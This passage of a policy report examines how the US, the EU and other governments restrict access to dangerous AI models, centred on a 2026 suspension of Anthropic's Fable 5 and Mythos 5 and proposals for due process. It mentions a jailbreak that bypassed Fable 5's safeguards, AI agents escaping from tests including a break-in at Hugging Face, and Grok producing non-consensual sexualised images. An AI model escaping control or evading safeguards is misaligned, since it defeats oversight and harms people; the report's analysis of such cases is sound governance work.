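These commitments concern how a company supervises its own models. They could reveal a dangerous model sooner, but they don't specify who may restrict it, on what evidence or for how long. The June order and Gold Eagle don't either. The August framework might, but only the government and the participating companies know whether it does. Outside that framework, officials can still ask a company to restrict access, and the Commerce Department can still send a letter, as they did in June.

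The secrecy also makes later staged releases, such as those of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, hard to interpret. OpenAI said it was cautious because of its own rating of Astra's hacking abilities. But neither developers nor officials have to disclose a government review, so a staged release that a company chose itself can look the same as one that officials requested.

### Could a company say no?

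A request is voluntary if a company can refuse it without being punished. By this test, requests about the most capable models are only partly voluntary. The law doesn't penalise a refusal, but Anthropic turned down a request on 12 June and became subject to a licence requirement the same day. The head of the export control bureau later hinted that the bureau could do the same to other companies.

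| | Anthropic, after refusing | OpenAI, after agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence for all foreign access | Commented on or approved the first customers |
| Who had access at first | Nobody | Roughly 20 customers |
| Time until the public had access | About 19 days | 13 days |

The shutdown was worse for Anthropic than the six-day difference suggests. Anthropic could not know on 12 June that the controls would end within weeks. It also had to take a product away from people who were already using it, which does more damage than a late launch. And Lutnick's order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it threatened the company's research as well as its sales. If only lost days mattered, a company would do better to refuse whenever it thought the chance of a similar shutdown was below about two in three (13 divided by 19).

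A company might also expect trouble from other parts of the government. Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court in August over the supply-chain-risk label that followed the company's refusal to allow some military uses. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Other developers could see that they might lose government business to a competitor if they refused.

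But that dispute was about the terms of a military contract, not the release of a model. It had also damaged relations before the June request, so Anthropic's experience is a poor guide to how officials would treat another company. Nor was the administration united against Anthropic. Axios reported in the spring that the White House was writing guidance to help agencies use the company's new models despite the Pentagon's label. A developer whose model officials badly want may therefore be more able to refuse a request than the June suspension suggests.

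OpenAI probably had reasons for agreeing besides fear of punishment. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models. OpenAI said a limited start was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and it wanted to help design the process for future models. It was also unsure how people might misuse Sol, so it used the preview to keep testing its safeguards and to see how often they blocked legitimate work.

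Even so, OpenAI had felt ready to launch Sol publicly before officials asked it to wait. It would probably have tested the model further anyway, but while the public was already using it.

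## How have governments outside the United States acted?

The European Union has a published procedure for taking a dangerous AI model off the market, which the US did not have in June 2026. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet. National regulators have restricted AI services several times to keep foreign services out, mostly under privacy or online-safety law.

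### What Article 93 allows

The power covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as cyberattacks, chemical and nuclear incidents, and loss of control over the AI.

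*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request three kinds of measure from a developer where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask the developer to meet its basic duties, such as documenting the model. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, but only if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

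The text doesn't require an evaluation before a withdrawal, so, read literally, it lets the Commission withdraw a model on less evidence than it needs to demand a repair. A court would be unlikely to accept this in an ordinary case, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) also treats withdrawal as the most extreme step.

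The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, meaning finished products built on a model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also disables the product for people who already have it. The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, because a developer that stops supplying answers has also disabled the model. Even a recall of an open-weight model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

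Article 93 uses the word "request", but under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The steps before a restriction

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, would normally go through four steps:

1. **Information.** The office asks the developer for documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
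2. **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, the office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to the source code, the weights and the servers that run the model. It can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record what the testers do.
3. **Dialogue.** The office can discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.
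4. **Measure.** The Commission requests a repair, a restriction, a withdrawal or a recall.

The dialogue is optional, but the developer has a right to be heard. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that this right is based on an older product-safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which the AI Act applies to developers. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision, tell the developer how to challenge it and normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond beforehand. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. The developer can also go to the EU's Court of Justice, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms.

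The Commission can also order emergency measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

The EU rules would have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June. By Anthropic's account, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave no specifics about the concern, so it would have failed the requirement to state exact grounds. But the rules might still have allowed a 90-minute deadline, because the Commission can act before hearing the developer if the danger is urgent enough.

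The Commission might also find it hard to prove that a jailbreak violates the Act. No developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a jailbreak alone doesn't show that a developer neglected its duties. The Commission would probably have to argue that the developer had failed to assess the risk properly or do enough to reduce it.

### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began. Its official explanation, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, called technical dialogue the Commission's "first tool of choice" and said it might use the stronger powers if dialogue was not enough.

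The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

In September a European Commission spokesperson said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German news site Heise, also reports that the Commission pointed to its power to restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission's immediate concern was a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

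*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Commission can act on these incidents, because the Act exempts research and testing. That exemption would not cover a model already on sale, such as Fable 5.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said information requests always come first and formal investigations could follow.

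Some campaigners and researchers want the Commission to go further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging it to use all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. A lack of staff may hold it back. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

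### Italy and ChatGPT in 2023

Italy was the first Western country to restrict a major chatbot. On 20 March 2023 a software bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Besides citing the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages.

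The order restricted the use of data, not the chatbot. But ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Three years later, a narrower legal order also led to the complete shutdown of Fable 5, whereas OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT in only one country.

The block was easy to evade with a virtual private network (VPN). *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined the GitHub output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Internet searches and network data also showed a rise in the use of tools that get around blocks. This suggests that many programmers soon regained access to ChatGPT, though some may have gone back to working without it.

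In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI explained its use of data more clearly, let people object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it. The evasion mattered little, because the Garante mainly wanted to change how OpenAI treated Italians' data.

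### DeepSeek from January 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and its chatbot rose to the top of app-store rankings. Regulators worried about the personal data that the app sent to China.

The Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored it. The companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately. Other authorities chose different measures:

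| Authority | What it did | Legal basis | Who could still use DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Garante, January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | EU data protection law | People who already had the app, and many who used the website |
| Australian government, February 2025 | Banned DeepSeek from government devices | Government security rules | Everyone else, and officials on their own devices |
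| South Korea's privacy commission, February 2025 | Had DeepSeek suspend new downloads | Korean data protection law | People who already had the app, and anyone using the website |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner, June 2025 | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act | Everyone, unless Apple and Google removed the app |

DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to the country's privacy law, changed its privacy policy and resumed downloads on 28 April 2025. South Korea's privacy commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, abroad without their consent.

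If a company doesn't cooperate, a regulator has to rely on others, such as app stores or internet providers, to restrict access. In Italy, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website was harder to block.

None of these measures kept the model itself out of a country, because DeepSeek had published R1's weights. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 through their cloud services within days of the Italian order. This was compatible with the regulators' aims, since a copy of R1 on a server in Milan can run without sending anyone's data to China.

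### Grok's image generation in 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. At the end of December 2025, X users began asking it to edit photographs of women to show them undressed or in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

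Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. Indonesia used rules that forbid online platforms to host prohibited content. Malaysia's communications regulator said it had already sent X and xAI formal notices, and that their replies relied too much on users reporting abuse. X remained available in Malaysia, so people there could still get answers from Grok's account on it. A VPN was enough to get around the other restrictions.

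The UK's media regulator, Ofcom, began an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Later that month, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the Commission's investigation as an earlier use of EU digital law against the risks of generative AI.

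On 14 January X announced that it would limit one function and keep the rest of Grok available. In all countries, Grok's account on X would stop editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothes. In countries where it was illegal to generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, X would also block all users from doing so. It did not name those countries.

For a regional block of this kind to work, the system has to identify the user's country and detect that the request is for a forbidden kind of image. If either check fails, the user gets the image. The block also has to cover every version of the product.

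X's measures soon proved incomplete. The Guardian found that it could still make videos of women stripping to bikinis with the separate Grok app and post them on X. Nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, often warning it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. These totals combine both countries, so they are stronger evidence of weak request filtering than of a failure to detect users' locations.

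Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X introduced further safeguards. Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban covers the whole EU, so a company no longer has to work out which member states forbid such images.

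### Keeping a service out and keeping technology in

Italy, South Korea and Malaysia were trying to protect people in their own territory. Location is the right test for that purpose, because the law protects a Canadian tourist in Rome as much as an Italian who lives there. A company can also apply the test without asking anyone for a passport. Location signals are imperfect, but a restriction still achieves most of its purpose if a few people get around it. If 5% of Italians had kept using ChatGPT through VPNs, the Garante would still have stopped most of the data processing it objected to.

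The US was trying to keep its own technology from certain people, wherever they were. Restricting access by location is not enough, because a Russian agent can work from Virginia or use an American company's account. A few failures also matter much more, since a single military intelligence service might be able to do most of the damage the government feared.

Restricting Grok by location in Britain stops people there from making the images, but it doesn't protect a British woman if someone in another country uses her photograph. To protect her, Grok would have to refuse such requests everywhere, as X had promised it would when people asked Grok's account to edit photographs of real people.

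### Was June a "kill switch"?

Many people abroad saw the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as proof that the US could cut them off from technology they relied on. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis writes that French politicians from the far right to the far left shared this view. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the suspension a clear case of a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called for support for the French AI developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesperson said the suspension showed that Europe needed more control over its technology, but also that measures should not discriminate against partners.

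Two days after the order, Kohli (2026) argued in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that a country without its own model depends on another government for access, however friendly the supplier. Kohli, who runs an Indian industry group representing more than 75 start-ups, proposes "sovereign AI", meaning models that a country trains, hosts and governs under its own law.

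Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on US-European relations, Elly Rostoum similarly argues that the US showed its allies it could use access to AI as a tool of foreign policy, with immediate effect and no meaningful way to appeal.

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, accepts that the dependence is real but denies that the US aimed the order at Europe. US officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. When the company later shut them down worldwide, the government seemed content.

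He thinks the order singled out foreigners because of the law the government used. Export controls can restrict a foreigner's access, but they offer no obvious way to stop an American from using an American model at home. He finds no alternative that officials could have used as quickly. US emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production. No US agency can recall AI software the way regulators recall unsafe medicines.

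This is a convincing account of 12 June, but it fits the partial exemption of 26 June less well, because that exemption restored access to Mythos 5 only for US organisations. The government may have started with them because it could check them more easily. Even so, for four days access depended on an organisation's country.

The argument for domestic models doesn't depend on whether the US meant to target Europe, because a hospital in Lyon loses the same tool either way. But a domestic model protects the hospital only if it is good enough to use. Christakis warns that giving up the strongest American models now would leave European banks and hospitals less able to find and repair their security flaws. A cheaper precaution is to keep using the best American model and keep a backup ready, such as an open-weight model running on local servers. The backup might be weaker, but no foreign government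 could switch it off.

Christakis also notes that Europe has long argued for this kind of intervention against dangerous AI. European authorities would also have faced pressure to act if they had received a credible warning about a model's safeguards. He criticises how the US acted, including its secrecy and its failure to consult or even notify its allies.

### What access allies have had

US allies already had uneven access to the strongest models before June. In May, OpenAI offered the European Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while the Commission's talks with Anthropic about Mythos had not yet reached the question of access, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted by KFGO. Anthropic also declined to meet with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European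 Commission access to new model*. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco at the end of the month to ask for access to Mythos.

Anthropic's 2 June expansion of Project Glasswing covered 15 countries, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Neither arrangement protected the organisations involved from the suspension on 12 June.

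Ordinary customers outside the US have been able to use Fable 5 again since 1 July. Anthropic's partners abroad had to wait longer for Mythos 5, and it is unclear how many of the organisations that now have access to Mythos models are outside the US.

In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* observed that European regulators could examine frontier models only if companies volunteered access. Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand access, though only to evaluate a model. This doesn't entitle a European bank or power company to use Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own systems. In September, the Commission said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about building its own secure test environments, but would not comment on which versions of their models were available in the EU.

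## Do such restrictions reduce risk, and what procedure should govern them?

The June suspension took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from anyone planning an attack, but also from the banks, power companies and software makers that wanted to repair their systems before an attack. A restriction like this reduces risk only if attackers lose more than defenders do.

### The case for restricting a model

Cyberattacks can do damage within hours, and some of it is permanent, as when a thief copies a bank's customer records. A suspension, by contrast, can end as soon as officials change their minds. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue against the June order but accept that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed.

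Suppose a three-week shutdown would cost a model's users $1 billion, and a successful attack would cost $100 billion. The shutdown is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a successful attack by more than one percentage point, so officials could justify it even if they thought an attack was unlikely. But if the attacker could get the same help from another model, the shutdown would cost users $1 billion without reducing the risk.

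Officials may also have evidence they can't publish, such as an intercepted message from a foreign intelligence service. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, called the shutdown reckless but was inclined to believe the people who had seen the government's briefings on the threat.

Secrecy justifies withholding evidence from the public, but not from everyone outside the department that acts on it. US judges already examine classified evidence in private in some national security cases. When nobody independent sees the evidence, outsiders can only guess at the government's motive. In *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes former White House adviser Dean Ball, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security.

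A third argument is that a developer shouldn't judge its own product, because it loses money whenever it decides that a jailbreak is serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, largely agrees. Two days before the order, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model.

This is a strong argument for an independent judge, but the government was a poor candidate in June. It was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and it acted after a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Outside experts could have helped. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said he had seen the Amazon research behind the decision. Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* quotes him as saying it contained "some valid findings but no unique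 capabilities" that justified such a reaction. President Trump's adviser David Sacks replied that a jailbreak that makes a cyber weapon usable is bound to be serious, which addresses what the model might do rather than what Amazon had shown it doing.

### What defenders lost

According to SC Media, Stamos led the group behind the security executives' 14 June open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The signatories warned that taking the best tools from defenders without a good reason was dangerous while adversaries were advancing rapidly.

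Some evidence suggests those tools were useful. Krikorian reports that a single Firefox release included fixes for 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview, the April model. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects.

But the projects had patched only 97 of those flaws. With about 1,500 still to fix, many maintainers could have kept busy during a three-week pause without running out of known problems. Krikorian himself says the scarce resource is the capacity to sort and patch flaws. The suspension probably did more harm to organisations that were using Mythos to write repairs, or to check private code that nobody else could examine.

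Security staff also lost less with Fable 5 than with Mythos 5, because Fable 5 refuses much security work. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the letter itself says Fable's strict safeguards became a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day". The complaint about Mythos 5 is stronger, because vetted organisations lost access to it even though the safeguards Amazon had bypassed were on Fable 5.

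Those organisations included some abroad. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many US allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. A presidential memorandum had said that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A week later, the order made Anthropic cut off US allies in a similar way.

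### Could attackers use something else?

According to the letter, GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all reproduce what Amazon had found. This claim agrees with Anthropic's re-test but has the same weakness, because it covers only the flaws Amazon reported.

Stamos told Axios that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find every security bug, and Amazon did not claim otherwise. Stamos also said that only the Mythos models could turn demonstrations like Amazon's into fully autonomous attacks. If he is right, Amazon's technique gave attackers little they didn't already have, but a technique that unlocked the full abilities of Mythos would give them a great deal.

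Krikorian cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview did so in three. Anthropic was therefore not the only company whose model could complete the attack, though ten attempts are too few to show which model was better.

Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders must assume their adversaries already have frontier models or earlier ones almost as powerful. This is a sensible assumption for someone protecting a power station, but it is less useful for deciding whether to restrict a model, because a restriction is meant to preserve whatever gap remains between those earlier models and the best ones.

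The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, doubts that export controls can work on hosted software. It argues that these controls depend on physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse that an inspector can visit. It adds that the June order did not stop an American from asking Fable a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner.

Forwarding would have defeated even a perfect nationality check. But the servers that run a hosted model are a chokepoint, and controlling them let Anthropic cut off everyone, though it couldn't cut off only foreigners.

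### Reporting flaws and losing customers

A shutdown can also discourage people from looking for the next jailbreak. Amazon reported a flaw, and every customer lost the product three days after launch. An independent researcher who uses Fable 5 for work might now hesitate to report a flaw, or might publish it anonymously. Developers might limit what outsiders can test if any finding could lead to an order.

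This is plausible, but there is no good evidence that it has happened. FAR.AI published its comparison of jailbreaks in July, and Anthropic invited researchers to submit more. The risk would be smaller if researchers knew that a report normally leads to a fix, and that officials must meet a separate, higher standard before restricting a model.

Another long-term drawback, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, is that customers may switch to models the US can't control. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as free of borders. Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the order at most affected the timing of the release and its marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to roughly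 61% among the top models in 2026. That rise began long before June, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. Still, once a customer moves to an open-weight model, neither the developer nor the government can cut off their access.

### When does a shutdown help?

A shutdown helps if the jailbreak unlocks something that attackers can't get elsewhere, and if finding an alternative will take them long enough for defenders to use the time, for example to train a new classifier or patch the most dangerous flaws.

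If Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak is right, the suspension did not reduce risk even on its first day, because attackers could already get the same help from Kimi. If the technique instead exposed Mythos-level hacking capabilities, as the government feared, whether the suspension reduced risk depends on how soon other models would catch up.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about four months overall. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for two models on cyber tasks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so on these figures open-weight models would match it between August and November, two to five months after 12 June.

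A suspension of less than three weeks fits easily within that period, and it was about as long as Anthropic needed to train the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. On the government's assumptions, a short suspension was reasonable because the company could block the known technique while the capability was still rare. A year-long suspension would have been much harder to defend, since attackers could have used an open-weight equivalent for most of that time.

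These estimates leave out several things that could make the useful period shorter or longer:

- **Hosted competitors.** GPT-5.6 Sol, which matched Mythos Preview on one hacking test, went on general sale in July with strong safeguards. An equally capable model with weak ones would end the useful period early.
- **Differences between skills.** An average across many tasks may not hold for hacking, and two models are a small sample for the cyber estimate.
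- **The cost of using a model.** A criminal who downloads the weights still needs expensive hardware and time to learn what the model can do. An intelligence service has both.
- **Changes in what companies publish.** If more companies keep their best weights private, as Alibaba did in November, open-weight models may fall further behind.

Amodei gives a longer estimate of the American lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him as writing that US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He leads a company that wants the government to protect that lead, and his figure covers Chinese models in general, not just open-weight ones. Even a 12-month lead would limit what restricting one American model could achieve.

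The time gained by restricting a model is valuable only if defenders use it. In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that organisations had limited time to strengthen their defences before AI-assisted attacks became far more common. A shutdown meant to give defenders time wastes some of it if they also lose the tools for this work. The 26 June exemption used the time better by returning Mythos 5 to selected defenders while Fable 5 stayed off.

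### Has anyone measured the effect?

No published study appears to have measured whether the June suspension prevented attacks, delayed repairs or changed overall risk. The claims on both sides are predictions and expert opinion.

It would be difficult to study whether such restrictions reduce risk. When Italy restricted ChatGPT in 2023, economists could compare programmers there with programmers in countries that still had access. In June 2026, everyone lost access to both models on the same evening, so there was no comparison group. Successful attacks may also stay hidden for months, and nobody can count the attacks that an unavailable model would have made possible.

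Measuring the losses to defenders would be easier. More than 100 US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, while others waited until after the controls ended. A researcher with access to their records could compare how many flaws each group fixed per week. The government chose the first group, so the two differ in other ways, but even a rough comparison would be better evidence than either side has now.

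### What was missing in June

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, accepts that national security requires officials to use their judgement, but she objects to "the absence of any meaningful process", in a remark Gold quotes. She also predicts that a government acting this way will end up with the heavy regulation it wants to avoid, because its approach makes a catastrophe or an abuse of power more likely.

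Krikorian says a proper process would need a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. The government published none of these in June. Giving Anthropic the reasons in writing would have made the order easier to challenge if they were weak and easier to accept if they were sound.

The order also had no end date. Asked in an interview published a week later whether he saw Anthropic as a national security threat, Trump said, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," according to Gold. The controls on Fable 5 lasted another 11 days. Trump was talking about the company rather than its models, but his answer shows how little the length of the restriction depended on any published test.

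### Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

In his June essay, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill with a more exact procedure. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. There would have to be a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

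On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further by proposing a law that would apply to models before their release, though he still called a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as public release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei also wanted a 60-to-90-day delay before a much more capable model could help develop its successors, with an exception for safety work.

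A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, notes that both companies want developers to show adequate safeguards before moving past certain levels of capability.

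| | Who decides | Evidence needed | Time limits | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June letter | Commerce secretary | A claimed risk of foreign military use | None | None in the letter |
| Anthropic's October draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment | A judge must agree before the suspension |
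| Amodei's November proposal | Regulators, using thresholds set by a qualified agency such as CAISI | Tests and audits showing unacceptable risk | 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors, which an agency can extend | Protections against arbitrary decisions, proposed in June without details |
| OpenAI's November principles | Shared standards, with no named decision-maker | Proof of sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold | Limits that change over time | None named |

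OpenAI's proposal is the least useful for a case like June's. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That may help decide when a new model needs extra scrutiny. But finding a jailbreak doesn't change a model's perplexity, so it can't help officials decide whether to withdraw a product already on sale. The essay is mainly about future systems far more capable than people.

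OpenAI points out that under any restriction, the most careful company loses ground to its competitors. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would prevent this. A published threshold for withdrawing a model would help in the same way, because Anthropic's competitors would face the same rule.

### Would the June order have passed?

Based on the public evidence, a judge applying Anthropic's October draft would probably have refused to suspend Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had found several vulnerabilities and written code for one, which falls far short of showing that a billion-dollar attack was imminent. Secret evidence that a foreign military was already using Mythos might have changed the result.

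Anthropic's draft bill sets a high standard for restricting access to a model, and Anthropic would benefit from it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the company is proposing rules for itself. The most worrying part of the standard is the word "imminent". An attacker can prepare in secret, so officials may have good evidence of a dangerous capability without knowing of any planned attack. A lower standard for restrictions of up to two weeks, with the high one kept for anything longer, would address this better.

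Federal courts already use a similar procedure for temporary restraining orders. An order granted without notice to the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. A rule like this for AI would let the government act on the first evening while guaranteeing the developer an early hearing. Evaluators could use the two weeks to try the jailbreak on harder targets.

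Testing before release could also make emergency orders less common, though it has to be rigorous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports and audits but doubts that they would be effective, since a company could write a report that satisfies the law without revealing much. The delay from testing may be tolerable. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China requires a security assessment before any public release, and that developers had registered more than 700 models there by the end of 2025. This shows that review need not halt an industry, but it doesn't show that the reviews catch dangerous hacking skills.

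A law should also treat public release and internal use separately. A ban on sales would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. When outsiders are misusing a model, the developer's staff need access to it to fix the problem, but the June order shut out Anthropic's foreign employees. Amodei's November proposal would let regulators choose which use to stop.

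### Bills before Congress

Several proposals in Congress would let the government block models. In July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

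Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would both let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

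By mid-October Congress had passed no federal AI law, and at the end of November Amodei was still asking for one. One obstacle is that Anthropic's October draft would override some state rules, and Democrats have resisted such overrides in other bills. But in his November essay Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed, so the company's position isn't entirely settled.

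### The comparison with grounding an aircraft

Amodei's model for regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US and can order airlines to repair or stop flying them. In March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the aircraft by emergency order. US law allows such an order without notice but requires the agency to begin a formal proceeding immediately. Boeing changed the flight-control software, and in November 2020 the FAA let the aircraft return to service.

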